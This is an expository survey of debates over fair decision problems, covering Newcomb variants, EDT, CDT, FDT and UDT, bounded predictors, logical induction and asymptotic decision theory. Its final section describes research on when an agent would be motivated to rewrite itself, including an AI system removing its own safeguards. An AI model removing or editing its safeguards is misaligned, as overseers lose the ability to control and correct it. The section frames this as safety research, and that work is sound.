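
Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb’s Problem* (2019), went looking for a problem in which EDT agents lose money and can't blame the boxes.

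He begins with a variant called Bluecomb, in which an observer fills box B for people with blue eyes. If the blue-eyed players happen to one-box and the green-eyed players happen to two-box, the one-boxers get rich while leaving $1,000 behind every month. Nobody would count their wealth in favour of one-boxing. Wells thinks Newcomb's problem is no better, since the predictor might scan brains for some property E that one-boxers tend to have. In his own problem, a fair coin therefore settles what is in the box:

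1. The coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000.
2. A predictor forecasts whether the agent will buy the box for $3,000 or take the same box for free.
3. The predictor turns a light on if the box holds the cheque and it forecast "free", and off if the box holds the invoice and it forecast "buy". Otherwise it tosses another coin to set the light.
4. The agent either looks at the light or pays $2,000 to choose without looking.
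5. The agent buys the box or takes it for free.

Paying $3,000 for something free looks like a plain mistake. With a predictor that is always right, though, the averages before any fee are:

| | Buy for $3,000 | Take for free |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| Light off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |
| All runs together | −$2,000 | $1,000 |

A buyer sees the light on only if the box holds the cheque, so buyers who see it on always clear $3,000. Agents that take the box for free and see the light on get the cheque two times in three. On average, buyers do better than free takers for either state of the light but $3,000 worse overall, because free takers see the light on three times in four and buyers see it on once in four.

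An EDT agent that had looked would compare the figures along a row, and so would buy no matter what the light showed. It can foresee this, so its best plan is to pay $2,000 not to look and then take the box for free, which averages −$1,000. A CDT agent reasons that nothing it does now can change the contents of the box, so it looks, takes the box for free and averages $1,000. Wells shows that each agent still makes these choices when the predictor is only 99% reliable.

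These figures assume that the agent does the same thing whether the light is on or off. If an agent bought only when the light was on, no forecast would be sure to come true, whatever the box contained. To test that agent as well, an author would have to rewrite the second step so that the predictor forecasts a policy.

EDT's defenders can point out that an EDT agent able to bind itself in advance would look at the light and take the box for free, just as the CDT agent does. Wells replies that the CDT agents can't bind themselves either, so this inability doesn't explain the gap between the two groups. A UDT agent doesn't need to bind itself, because it picks the policy with the best overall average, and it earns $1,000.

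In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020), Ahmed denies that Wells has described any single decision problem in which EDT agents have the same opportunities as CDT agents but do worse. He extracts four problems from Wells's example and argues that EDT agents do at least as well as CDT agents in each. He also offers his own case, in which CDT agents have the same opportunities as EDT agents but end up poorer.

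Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, explains Ahmed's objection to the comparison. At the first stage, the EDT agent knows that it will use EDT later and the CDT agent knows that it will use CDT later, so they have different evidence about what happens next. The payoffs are consistent with this explanation. An agent that will buy after looking does better to pay the fee, which is worth −$1,000, than to look, which is worth −$2,000, whereas looking is worth $1,000 to an agent that will take the box for free anyway.

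But Weatherson thinks Ahmed's standard would also rule out the argument against two-boxers. In Newcomb's problem, the CDT agent expects an empty box and the EDT agent expects a full one, so they too have different beliefs about their situation. This seems right. If such a difference keeps Wells's case from counting against EDT, it also keeps Newcomb's problem from counting against CDT.

Weatherson adds a game that avoids the difficulty. The agent sees a fair coin land and says "up" or "down". A demon, which has forecast the agent's policy but can't see the coin, hears the word and guesses how the coin landed. The agent's payoffs are:

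| Coin | Agent says | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads | Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails | Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails | Down | 0 | 44 |

Every agent says "up" on heads. On tails, an EDT agent expects the demon to have foreseen its answer. If it says "down", this reveals how the coin landed, and the agent gets 44. If it says "up" on both heads and tails, the demon learns nothing about the coin and guesses at random, so the agent gets 34 on average. The EDT agent therefore says "down" on tails and averages 42 over heads and tails.

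Gallow's version of CDT adds up the payoffs from each word under both forecasts. When the coin lands tails, the totals are 74 for "up" and 66 for "down". An agent following this theory always says "up", so the demon never learns anything, and the average payoff is (40 + 400 + 40 + 28) / 4 = 127. Both agents know the same things when the coin lands tails, so different evidence can't explain the gap between their averages.

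Weatherson doesn't conclude that EDT is wrong. If we replace the 400 with x, the agent that always says "up" averages (108 + x) / 4, which is less than EDT's 42 when x is below 60. But EDT and CDT differ only on tails, and neither uses x to decide what to do there. A UDT agent does use x, because it compares whole policies, which are what average earnings over all runs evaluate. EDT and CDT choose single acts after the coin has landed, so it isn't surprising that sometimes one averages more and sometimes the other does.

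A comparison between agents can reverse depending on which runs are averaged. Schwarz's blog post *Why ain'cha rich?* (2021) discusses bets on games between the Yankees and the Red Sox, which the Yankees win 90% of the time. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before betting, each person hears from a perfect predictor whether their bet will win. Red Sox backers win more than Yankees backers among people who hear "win", and lose less among people who hear "lose". Over all games, however, Red Sox backers lose an average of 70 cents per bet, while Yankees backers gain an average of 70 cents.

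Ahmed would sort the runs by what the agent knew when it chose. Schwarz would sort them by everything outside the agent's control, including the contents of box B. FDT's supporters pool runs that both would separate. Schwarz admits that he has no neutral argument for his way of sorting, and says the same of his opponents. An agent's designer has a practical reason to pool all the runs, because the designer must choose before any light comes on or any predictor speaks. That reason doesn't settle what an agent should do once it is looking at the light.

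### Predictors that go by a trait

Wells's use of brain property E resembles an objection to FDT that William MacAskill raised in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). FDT one-boxes on the grounds that an accurate predictor contains a model of the agent's decision function. MacAskill points out that a predictor can be accurate without such a model. If Scots tended to one-box and the English tended to two-box, the predictor could use nationality instead.

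Suppose half the players are Scottish and half are English, 90% of the Scots one-box, 90% of the English two-box, and the predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B only for Scots. With $1,000 in the other box, one-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers $101,000. A predictor that modelled each player and was right 90% of the time would produce the same averages. But here a Scot who switches to two-boxing gets $1,001,000, while an English player who switches to one-boxing gets nothing.

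An FDT agent that knows how this predictor works takes both boxes, because nothing in the predictor computes the agent's decision function. An EDT agent that knows its own nationality also takes both, because its choice is no further evidence about what the box contains. Wells makes the same point about eye colour. The payout rule also fails the equal-payoff test for policies, because a Scottish player and an English player with the same policy get different amounts. So this isn't an example of FDT failing on a fair problem. It does show that a problem is underspecified if its author says that "the predictor is right 90% of the time" but not what the predictor bases its predictions on.

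Yudkowsky and Soares restate Yudkowsky's test for telling predictors from mere correlates. A CDT agent will accept a binding pledge to one-box if it is offered before the predictor makes its forecast. The agent will refuse a binding pledge not to smoke in the Smoking Lesion, because the pledge has no effect on the lesion. A pledge to one-box is equally useless if the predictor bases its forecast on nationality. For Wells's brain scan, the result depends on whether a person who took the pledge would come to have property E. If so, the scan detects the person's policy, and E is not much like blue eyes.

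MacAskill's harder objection concerns the cases between a lesion that happens to put money in boxes and a predictor that reasons about the agent. If one gradually made the lesion more complicated until it amounted to such a predictor, FDT would at some stage switch from two-boxing to one-boxing. He finds it implausible that a tiny physical change should matter so much.

Dependence comes in degrees. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an imperfect model weakens the link between forecast and choice without removing it. Suppose the predictor uses a perfect model of the agent with probability m and goes by nationality otherwise. For any given player, one-boxing then gains an average of m × $1,000,000 and costs $1,000, so FDT switches from two-boxing to one-boxing at m = 0.001. At m = 0.0011, one-boxing is better by only $100 on average. FDT's advice changes abruptly, but the two choices have nearly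 equal average payoffs near the switch, as they do under any rule that picks the larger of two averages.

This only partly answers the objection, because it assumes that the predictor definitely does or doesn't contain a model of the agent. Yudkowsky and Soares give clear examples, such as two calculators working out the same sum, but no precise criterion for deciding when a physical process is computing someone's decision function. If the agent is a program, an author can do without a criterion by replacing the agent's policy, keeping everything else about it the same, and seeing whether the forecast changes, but nobody can run this test on a person.

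Some defenders of EDT reject the distinction altogether. The forum post *Did EDT get it right all along?* argues for one-boxing even in medical versions of Newcomb's problem, where the choice correlates with something like a gene or a lesion.

### Asking about observations that never happen

"Transparent Newcomb" is the name of several problems in which the agent sees into both boxes before choosing. Wells and Gallow have the predictor forecast only the act, which leads to the trouble with contrary agents described earlier. A well-defined version has to state what the predictor supposes the agent sees. The predictor might predict what the agent would do on seeing a full box, or on seeing an empty one. It might make both predictions and fill the box only if both are "one-box", or it might toss a coin to decide which prediction to make.

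With a perfect predictor and the usual sums, the four versions give these averages:

| Policy | Asks about a full box | Asks about an empty box | Requires one-boxing in both | Asks one question at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| One-box if full, two-box if empty | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $500,500 |
| Two-box if full, one-box if empty | $0 | $1,001,000 | $0 | $500,500 |
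| Always two-box | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The best policy depends heavily on which case the predictor considers. If it predicts only what the agent would do on seeing a full box, the agent gains nothing by leaving the $1,000 when the box is empty. If it predicts only what the agent would do on seeing an empty box, being disposed to leave the $1,000 in that case earns the agent $1,000,000, and the best policy earns another $1,000 by taking both boxes when the large one is full. An agent with this policy never sees an empty box, because the predictor fills the box for agents that would leave the $1,000 if it were empty.

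CDT and EDT agents take both boxes whatever they see, so they get $1,000 in every version. Wells describes a variant in which an agent may pay to choose before looking into the box. With a predictor that is right 90% of the time, an EDT agent expects $900,000 if it chooses without looking and $101,000 if it looks, so it would pay up to $799,000 to choose before looking.

Dai's coin-toss problem, a version of counterfactual mugging, raises the question of unseen observations without any boxes. The agent starts with $100 and collects $10,000 on tails only if the predictor expects it to give back the $100 on heads. If the predictor is right with probability p, an agent that would pay averages $50 + p × $5,000, and an agent that would refuse averages $100 + (1 − p) × $5,000. Paying is the better policy whenever p is above 0.505. At p = 0.99, paying averages $5,000, compared with $150 for refusing.

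The objection to paying is that the agent hears the request only after the coin has landed heads. By then it can no longer receive the $10,000, so it gains nothing by handing over $100. CDT and EDT agents therefore refuse, but a UDT agent pays because it chose its policy by considering both outcomes of the coin flip.

An environment that depends on policies may depend on how an agent would respond to any observation, but an author can set a stricter limit, such as requiring that every agent have some chance of actually making the observation. Counterfactual mugging meets this requirement because the coin lands heads half the time for both agents that pay and agents that refuse. Transparent Newcomb doesn't meet it if a perfect predictor fills the box based on what the agent would do on seeing it full, because an agent that always two-boxes never sees a full box. If the predictor is right only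 99% of the time, that agent sees a full box in about one run in a hundred, so the problem meets the requirement.

That is an odd result, since the two problems hardly differ. A looser rule requires only that some agent could make the observation. It allows both versions and still excludes the mind reader who pays people for what they would do in a different problem altogether.

### Whether the agent's beliefs are true of it

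An environment can treat agents equally and still mislead some of them. The Smoking Lesion is the standard example. Yudkowsky and Soares give people with the lesion a 99% chance of cancer and everyone else a 1% chance. They don't say how strongly smoking correlates with the lesion, so suppose that half of all people have it, including 95% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers. An agent that applies these figures to itself puts its risk of cancer at 94.1% if it smokes and 5.9% if it refrains.

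CDT agents in the Smoking Lesion smoke whether or not they have the lesion, because smoking does them no harm. Out of a thousand CDT agents, all smoke, about 500 have the lesion and about 500 get cancer. So the claim that 95% of smokers have the lesion is false of these smokers. An agent that knows it follows CDT must either disbelieve the statistics or decide that they don't apply to it. Demski concludes that nobody can consistently put a CDT agent into this problem.

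An EDT agent that takes the figures at face value is just as badly misinformed. It refrains every time and expects an average of $941,000. But half of these agents have the lesion too, so the EDT agents average $500,000, compared with $501,000 for the CDT agents.

One repair is to let the lesion cause an urge to smoke that the agent can notice before choosing. Once the agent has noticed the urge, it gets no further evidence about the lesion from its choice, so an EDT agent smokes as well. Philosophers call this the tickle defence.

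Demski calls a problem calibrated for an agent if the beliefs the problem supplies match what happens when that agent faces it, and gives two versions of this condition.

Observation calibration compares an agent's beliefs with the runs in which its observation is true. If the agent hears that the coin landed heads, its beliefs must match the frequencies among runs with heads, given how that agent chooses. Transparent Newcomb can meet this condition for any agent, even though the predictor may consider what the agent would do on seeing a full box that never appears.

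Subjective-state calibration is stricter because it checks the agent's beliefs against every occasion on which the problem calls the agent in that state of mind, including calls that a predictor makes only to get a forecast. A predictor may not query an agent that is certain the box is full, because the box might turn out to be empty. It must query an agent that sees what looks like a full box and knows that it may be inside a forecast.

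The two conditions lead to different behaviour in counterfactual mugging. Suppose the environment calls the agent once in each run, for real on heads and for a forecast on tails. Under observation calibration, an agent that receives the request is sure that the coin landed heads, so a CDT agent refuses. Under subjective-state calibration, the agent must assign a probability of one half to being in a forecast. Agreeing is then equally likely to bring the real agent $10,000 or cost it $100, an average gain of $4,950, so a CDT agent that cares about the real agent's money agrees to pay.

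Counting forecasts means that even an unused forecast can change the probabilities. If the environment also ran a forecast on heads and discarded the answer, two calls in three would happen on heads. The probability of tails would fall from one half to one third, even though the payoffs would stay the same. An author who uses this condition also needs a view on how an agent should reason when it might be any of several copies, and philosophers disagree about that.

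Demski leans towards observation calibration because it allows more problems, including those with powerful predictors, though he can imagine deciding that the two conditions are equally general. If agents compete on average earnings under observation calibration, UDT is optimal. But UDT needs a prior, the beliefs an agent starts from before it observes anything, and these problems don't supply one. For each problem some UDT agent does best, but no single UDT agent does best on all of them. Demski also allows that an agent who cares only about the world it is actually in can reasonably refuse to pay on heads.

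Lewis would have rejected calibration as a requirement. In *Causal Decision Theory*, also from 1981, he held that a theory of choice should also serve people who are only partly rational, particularly those who don't know themselves well. Someone may face the Smoking Lesion without realising that they will smoke, and they still need advice. In another post, *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, Schwarz similarly says that to face Newcomb's problem, people need only believe that someone has predicted their choice.

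Lewis gives a further reason in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, where he argues that an agent that is still deliberating can't already be certain what it will do. Observation calibration requires that certainty of an agent that always makes the same choice. For example, a CDT agent always two-boxes in Newcomb's problem, so it would have to give one-boxing a probability of zero. Zero probabilities are a particular problem for EDT, which evaluates an act by conditioning on the agent performing it. That calculation is undefined if the act has zero probability. Demski acknowledges this and thinks there are several ways to modify EDT or the calibration condition.

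Lewis's argument works well for advising people, who often misjudge themselves, but it is a weaker reason for judging a theory by its earnings. A designer has no reason to build an agent with false beliefs about its own behaviour. If an environment supplies such beliefs (or plants false memories, which is much the same), the agent's losses are weak evidence about its way of choosing. Demski concedes that calibration is an idealisation, since real agents are often wrong and don't always learn better. He would replace it only with an account of what an agent can learn about its situation and itself.

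A problem can reveal an agent's mistake if it is calibrated for that agent, even if it is miscalibrated for another. Comparing two agents' earnings requires a problem that is calibrated for both. Demski usually counts miscalibration in an agent's favour, because it means the agent could never end up in the situation described, but he expects exceptions.

### A test for comparing two agents

Before reading anything into the fact that one agent earned more than another, an author can go through these steps:

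1. Write out the whole payout rule, including what any predictor goes by, which observations it asks about and how often it is wrong. Two results for "Transparent Newcomb" may belong to different problems.
2. Put each agent in the other's place before the environment does anything, and leave everything else as it was, including nationality, eye colour and past record. If the money stays with the place, the difference in earnings tells us nothing about the agents.
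3. Work out what happens with each agent inside, and compare it with the beliefs the problem supplies. If they disagree for either agent, repair the problem or drop the comparison.
4. Say which runs the average covers. Averages over all runs compare policies. Averages over runs with the same observation, or with the same contents in the boxes, compare acts in those circumstances.

Schwarz imagines a dinner at which guests with a record of endorsing CDT order from a five-star menu, while guests with a record of endorsing EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The CDT guests eat better, but the comparison fails at the second step, because a follower of CDT with an EDT guest's record could get nothing better than stale bread either.

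In Newcomb's problem, the payoff depends on when the swap happens. If a two-boxer replaces a one-boxer before the forecast, the predictor leaves box B empty and the two-boxer gets $1,000. If the swap happens after the forecast, box B is already full and the two-boxer gets $1,001,000. Someone deciding which agent to build and send into the problem should swap before the forecast. Lewis and Chloe would swap afterwards, because they want to know what to do with the boxes already on the table.

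## Handling predictors with limited computing power

In the problems so far, how often the predictor is right is assumed. A real predictor has to calculate its forecast, and it may have less computing power than the agent.

According to *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), a predictor needs only slightly more computing power than the agent it predicts, much as a program that takes n^2.0001 steps can simulate any program that takes n^2. Getting enough information about the agent is harder, though it is easier for software than for people. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) points out that a predictor could easily copy the state of an AI on an ordinary digital computer, because such computers are designed to allow it. The main obstacle to predicting a software agent is therefore computing time, and the difficulties begin when the agent has more of it than the predictor.

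### Agent Simulates Predictor

Gary Drescher devised a version of Newcomb's problem in which extra computing power costs the agent money. Its name, Agent Simulates Predictor, describes what happens:

1. The predictor can't run the agent's program to the end. It knows that the agent follows UDT and has a great deal of computing power, and it reasons from those two facts.
2. The agent can run the predictor's whole program, and does so before choosing.
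3. The simulation shows the agent what is in box B. The agent now treats the contents as certain whatever it does, so taking both boxes looks $1,000 better.
4. The predictor can't follow the agent's simulation, but it can follow the argument in step 3. It concludes that the agent will take both boxes, and leaves box B empty.
5. The agent's simulation correctly shows an empty box. The agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

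A UDT agent would normally one-box, because it chooses a policy without updating on its observations. But here the agent has calculated the forecast rather than observed it, and in the usual formal versions of UDT, the agent treats whatever it can prove as settled. Thinking for longer is also a kind of updating, and nobody has found a fully satisfactory way for an updateless agent to avoid it.

Extra knowledge does not always hurt the agent. Suppose the predictor can search through longer proofs, but the agent has stronger axioms, which let it prove that the predictor's proof system never proves anything false. The agent can then show in a few lines that the predictor will fill box B if and only if the agent one-boxes, without working out which will happen. It one-boxes and gets $1,000,000. If the predictor has the stronger axioms and the agent has the longer search, the agent works out what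 the predictor did, takes both boxes and gets $1,000. *agent simulates predictor using second level oracles* sets up the same contrast using a halting oracle, an idealised device that can tell whether any given program will ever stop, and an oracle one level stronger.

The losing agent "proves" that one-boxing would bring nothing, although a predictable one-boxer would have received a million. This weakens the defense that the agent's axioms don't show the predictor's reasoning to be reliable.

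### Why the same choice can earn different amounts

Consider a predictor that runs the agent's program for 1,000 steps. If the program has given an answer by then, the predictor fills or empties box B accordingly. If not, it falls back on a default. Four programs would get the following:

| Program | Steps before answering | Default: empty | Default: full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick one-boxer | 10 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
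| Slow one-boxer | 1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Quick two-boxer | 10 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Slow two-boxer | 1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

The two one-boxers have the same policy, but with an empty default one of them gets a million and the other gets nothing. With a full default, the two-boxers get different payoffs instead. Either way, the problem fails the equal-payoff test for policies. It passes the test for source code, because source code determines running time.

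The default also determines whether computing power helps or hurts. An agent that simulates this predictor uses more than 1,000 steps and so triggers the default. The agent leaves with $1,000 if the default is an empty box and $1,001,000 if it is a full one. Drescher's predictor is harder to exploit because it reasons about the agent in general terms and doesn't have to give up when its steps run out.

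A powerful agent can still do well with an empty default by answering "one-box" in its first few steps, because the result depends on how much computing the agent does before it decides, not on how much it could do. Vladimir Nesov suggested this remedy for Agent Simulates Predictor itself. The agent would decide quickly, using a small fraction of its resources, to give the predictor a chance to work out what it will do. It is hard to get an agent to recognize, in those few steps, that it should stop.

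Deciding early gives some CDT agents a reason to one-box, since an agent on its 500th step might be inside the predictor's trial run. The trial run ends after 1,000 steps, so an agent on its 1,001st step knows that it isn't inside it.

This dependence on running time is milder than the rigging in the Alphabetical Box. An agent that weighs consequences can still win the million here if it does so briefly, whereas in the Alphabetical Box it would have to stop weighing them.

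### A bargaining game that the better predictor loses

According to Dai, Drescher's problem is a distilled form of a bargaining problem. Soares and Fallenstein describe the bargaining game, in which two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives that many dollars, and otherwise both get nothing. One player is a human, and the other is a UDT agent that can simulate the human completely.

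The human doesn't know how UDT works but has heard that a UDT agent is a very powerful predictor. If the human writes 9, the agent will foresee this and write 1, its best reply, because writing 0 earns it nothing and any number above 1 takes the total past 10. So the human writes 9 and gets $9, despite being the weaker predictor, and the agent gets $1.

An agent that always wrote 5 could do better. A human who knew this would also write 5, and both would get $5. But the human has to know this before choosing a number, because if the human writes 9, both get nothing.

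Suppose a second agent gives the same reply to every number but has no reputation for prediction. A cautious human might respond to this difference in reputation by writing 5 against the second agent and 9 against the famous predictor. The second agent would then get $5 and the famous predictor $1, although both have the same policy.

Committing early is risky when both players try it. If each decides to write 9 before looking at what the other will do, the total is 18 and both get nothing. Demski describes two UDT agents in this position as racing to make the least informed decision. Each wants to settle its policy first so that the other has to adapt, but then it has less time to work out how the other will respond. Committing early is a good strategy against a predictor that only forecasts, but much less reliable against a player that is also trying to commit.

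### Three classes of fair problem

The programmer Vladimir Slepnev defined three classes of fair problems for UDT agents and considers them basically equivalent. Agent Simulates Predictor belongs to none of them.

His first class consists of single-player extensive-form games. Such a game is a tree of chance events and decisions, with a payoff at the end of each branch. Decision points that the player can't tell apart form an information set, and the player must follow the same rule at all of them. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's query and the real choice are two points in one information set. One-boxing at both brings $1,000,000 and two-boxing at both brings $1,000, so the best rule is easy to find.

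One can try to draw Agent Simulates Predictor as a decision tree by treating the forecast as something the agent sees, as if the boxes were transparent. The tree must then specify how the predictor treats an agent that always defies the forecast. Let y be the probability that it forecasts one-boxing for such an agent. Defying the forecast averages y × $1,001,000, which beats the $1,000,000 for always one-boxing only if y is above 1000/1001. Otherwise the tree recommends one-boxing. But every agent that always one-boxes gets the million in this tree, however long it takes to decide, so the tree leaves out the predictor's limited computing power, which was the point of the problem.

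Slepnev's second class consists of programs with access to a halting oracle. The environment is a program that calls the agent, and the agent can ask the oracle whether a statement has a proof. It proceeds as follows:

1. If there is a proof that it will not take some action, it takes that action.
2. For each action, it looks for a proof of the form "if I take this action, the payoff is u".
3. It takes the action with the highest proved payoff.

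The opening step, in which the agent takes any action it proves it won't take, prevents an error. If the agent could prove that it won't one-box, then "if I one-box, I get nothing" would be true simply because the "if" part is false, and the same would hold for any other payoff. Because the agent would respond to such a proof by one-boxing, a reliable proof system can't contain one. In Newcomb's problem, the agent then finds a payoff of $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing. If some action has no provable payoff, the algorithm gives up, and Slepnev comments at that step that the universe is unfair.

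The third class uses formulas of provability logic, the formal system behind FairBot. *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* explains what it means for an action to lead to an outcome where ordinary causation doesn't apply, as among the truths of arithmetic. It represents the agent and the environment as formulas that may refer to each other and to what is provable. Fairness is easy to establish in the common case where the environment runs the agent but does not depend on what can be proved about it. Two agents with the same output then necessarily get the same payoff. A predictor that reasons about the agent instead of running it falls outside this case.

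None of the classes represents limits on computing time. A game tree doesn't record how long the player thinks, an oracle answers at once, and "provable" in the logic means provable by a proof of any length. Agent Simulates Predictor depends on logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about something that follows from what one knows but that one hasn't yet worked out. Slepnev agreed that the problem doesn't seem fair in spirit, but he had found no class of fair problems made of ordinary programs without oracles, and he left the question open.

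### Fairness over a long sequence of problems

A different definition does include Agent Simulates Predictor. It replaces the single problem with an endless sequence of problems and compares payoffs late in the sequence.

The predictor in this version is a logical inductor. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents a computable algorithm that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language and improves these probabilities over time. The algorithm learns patterns that help it predict which statements are true before it can check them. For example, it could learn to predict that a program will output "one-box" even when it has no time to run the program's calculations.

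*Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* describes a decision theory built on logical inductors. The theory originally counted a problem as fair if agents that select the same action get the same result. Its technical condition extends this to agents whose choices are close. For any payoff margin ε, there must be a margin δ such that if two agents' choices on a given turn differ by less than δ in expectation, their payoffs differ by less than ε. So if the difference between two agents' choices shrinks to zero as the sequence goes on, the difference between their payoffs must too.

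Suppose a predictor has watched an agent one-box in k of n rounds, and fills box B with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2). It treats the quick and slow one-boxers the same from the start, because it looks only at their choices. An agent's source code affects the prediction only through those choices. By the standard of the earlier sections, this environment depends only on the agent's actions, though over many rounds.

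If the predictor can also inspect the program for 1,000 steps, it recognises the quick one-boxer at once and fills the box every time, but it still has to learn about the slow one from experience. The slow one-boxer averages $500,000 less than the quick one in round 1 and $10,000 less in round 99. Its average shortfall is about $6,486 a round over the first thousand rounds and about $13 over the first million. The unfairness shrinks with more rounds but never reaches zero, and it is greatest for a slow one-boxer that plays only one round.

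Experimenting with both actions misleads an agent here. The standard way to make decisions with a logical inductor is to occasionally try an action at random and compare the results. The predictor lacks the computing power to predict these trials, so two-boxing always seems to pay $1,000 more. The agent gradually shifts to two-boxing, the predictor learns to expect it, and the agent ends up with $1,000 a round. Bell and colleagues' learners failed in much the same way.

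Asymptotic decision theory avoids the trap by comparing whole strategies. The agent has a finite list of models of its environment. It discards any model that gives the wrong payoff for the agent itself, then picks the remaining model that offers the highest payoff. In the correct model, the strategy "always one-box" determines both the forecast and the choice, and earns $1,000,000, so an agent that learns to use this model one-boxes.

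### The mistake in the proof

The theory included a theorem that the strategy-comparing part of the agent would do at least as well, in the long run, as every strategy on its list. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* reports that the theorem is false and can't be repaired.

In one counterexample, the agent scores 1 point if it makes the same move as an opponent that picks left or right with the agent's own probabilities. "Always left" and "always right" both score 1. Because they tie, the agent divides its choices evenly between them, so it matches the opponent only half the time and scores 0.5. The proof wrongly assumed that a mixture of two equally good strategies is as good as either one.

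Another counterexample resembles Skalse's trap. A predictor puts $1,000 in whichever of two boxes it expects this particular agent not to take. One box is shiny, which makes it worth an extra $10. The agent keeps regretting the box it didn't take, and ends up choosing the shiny one about 50.5% of the time. Always taking the same box, whichever it was, would average $505, but the agent averages $5.05. The write-up gives $502.50 and $5.025, which seems to be an error. Any two agents that take the same box get the same amount, so the problem is fair by the theory's definition.

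Under the write-up's replacement condition, an environment is regret-free if the agent expects to do at least as well by optimising for that environment as by optimising for any other. This excludes the trap but allows a version in which the predictor works against whoever is choosing. However, regret-free environments can still systematically penalise some other decision theory. Defining the condition separately for each agent would fix that, but a simple agent could then dismiss an ordinary game as unfair to it.

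Another weakness of asymptotic decision theory is that it favours whichever surviving model predicts the best outcome. With an infinite list of models, it could keep pressing a button that gives electric shocks, because some model would always predict that the shocks were about to stop. These weaknesses do not change the fact that a predictor that learns only from choices must treat equal histories equally. But showing that a problem is fair in the long run does not show that asymptotic decision theory, or any other theory, does best on it.

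### Can a predictor be too weak to count?

Vanessa Kosoy, who studies the theory of learning agents, divides weak predictors by what they respond to. If a predictor learns from the agent's past choices, the agent can discover that one-boxing for long enough causes the predictor to fill the box, and the agent will settle on one-boxing. If a predictor analyses the agent's source code and ignores what the agent does, the agent will settle on two-boxing. Kosoy was never convinced that this second kind of problem is fair.

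She illustrates the objection with a half-serious joke about a "predictor" that is a single line of code. It always defects, and a comment beside it claims that it does so only because it knows the other player will defect. If a predictor can be arbitrarily weak, this program counts as one, yet nobody would blame an agent for failing to get it to cooperate.

Demski agrees that an agent should ignore a predictor that is weak enough. He was willing to stop requiring a good theory to handle purely logical versions of the problem, but he doesn't think every predictor that ignores past choices is like the one-line program. A logical inductor with the agent's source code could learn from smaller problems of the same kind and predict correctly in the first round, when there are no past choices to learn from. An agent that was going to one-box would then get more in that round.

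The difference matters most when the agent cares little about the future. Suppose the predictor forecasts that the agent will repeat its previous choice. One-boxing costs $1,000 now and brings $1,000,000 in the next round, so it pays if the agent values next-round money at more than a thousandth of present money. Kosoy thinks a less patient agent should two-box, because it prefers the immediate $1,000. Demski accepts this for a predictor that only copies past choices. But if the predictor has analyzed the agent beforehand, the impatient agent loses $1,000,000 in the current round by two-boxing, and Demski doesn't think impatience can justify that.

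Kosoy replies that an agent with much more computing power than the predictor could work out the forecast and do the opposite, so one can't also assume that the predictor is likely to be right. Demski answers that the agent could do this but has no reason to, so the predictor has no reason to expect it.

She also asks how the agent could know that the predictor will be right the first time. If it has learned this from meeting many predictors, it will also have learned that one-boxing gets the box filled. Demski suggests that the agent could learn it by thinking, and spend the first part of its time practising on smaller problems. It might notice that deciding early helps when someone is trying to predict it. But it might notice too late, and he concedes that two-boxing is then probably the best it can do.

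Kosoy found this fairly reasonable and sketched a version for her own type of agent, which can learn that running programs that need a lot of computation makes it unpredictable. That narrows the disagreement considerably. The one-line program gives the same forecast for every agent, whereas Demski's predictor would give a different forecast for an agent that settled on one-boxing early. An author can test for this difference by replacing the agent with a simple program that one-boxes at once. If the forecast doesn't change, the supposed predictor is a fixed feature of the environment, and two-boxing is right.

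### Describing a limited predictor

The phrase "a weak predictor" leaves open most of what determines the payoff. Several common designs depend on quite different facts about the agent:

| What the predictor does | What the payoff can depend on |
|---|---|
| Runs the agent until it answers | The agent's policy |
| Runs the agent for a fixed number of steps | Its policy and how quickly it answers |
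| Searches for a proof of limited length | Its policy and how easily someone can prove what it will do |
| Learns only from the agent's earlier choices | The history of its actions |
| Learns from other agents' choices | Whatever the predictor uses to match this agent with the others |

The last design can bring back the problem of the Scottish and English players, because two agents with the same policy may resemble different groups.

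For a predictor with a computing budget, the author should state the budget in steps or proof length and what happens when it runs out. For a predictor that learns, the author should state whose choices it has seen, what it forecasts before it has seen any, and how many rounds there will be. A known final round can matter a great deal, because if the predictor foresees that the agent will two-box in that round, the agent gains nothing by one-boxing in the round before, and the same reasoning can then apply to earlier rounds.

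The problem description must also specify what the agent knows about the predictor's limits and its rule for filling the box. If the agent knows that the predictor will run the agent's program for 1,000 steps and leave the box empty unless the program has answered "one-box" by then, it only needs to give that answer in time. An agent that knows only that the predictor has less computing power than it does may spend its first 1,000 steps working out how much less, and so lose the million.

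## Using fairness to prove that an agent will not rewrite itself

An agent that can edit its own program may do so to suit its environment, as in the harsher version of the Alphabetical Box, which rewards agents for how they decide. Some agents would rewrite themselves even in a fair environment. For example, a CDT agent would turn itself into a one-boxer if it could do so before Newcomb's predictor made its forecast.

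In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) look for conditions under which an agent has no reason to rewrite itself. They say that a set of properties "tiles" if an agent with those properties is not motivated to change them, so the properties repeat over time like tiles across a floor. Their main concern is AI safety, since a safeguard is of little use if the system that has it is motivated to remove it. They hope that similar theorems will eventually show when people can trust an AI's decisions, and when an AI would be content to leave people's decisions alone.

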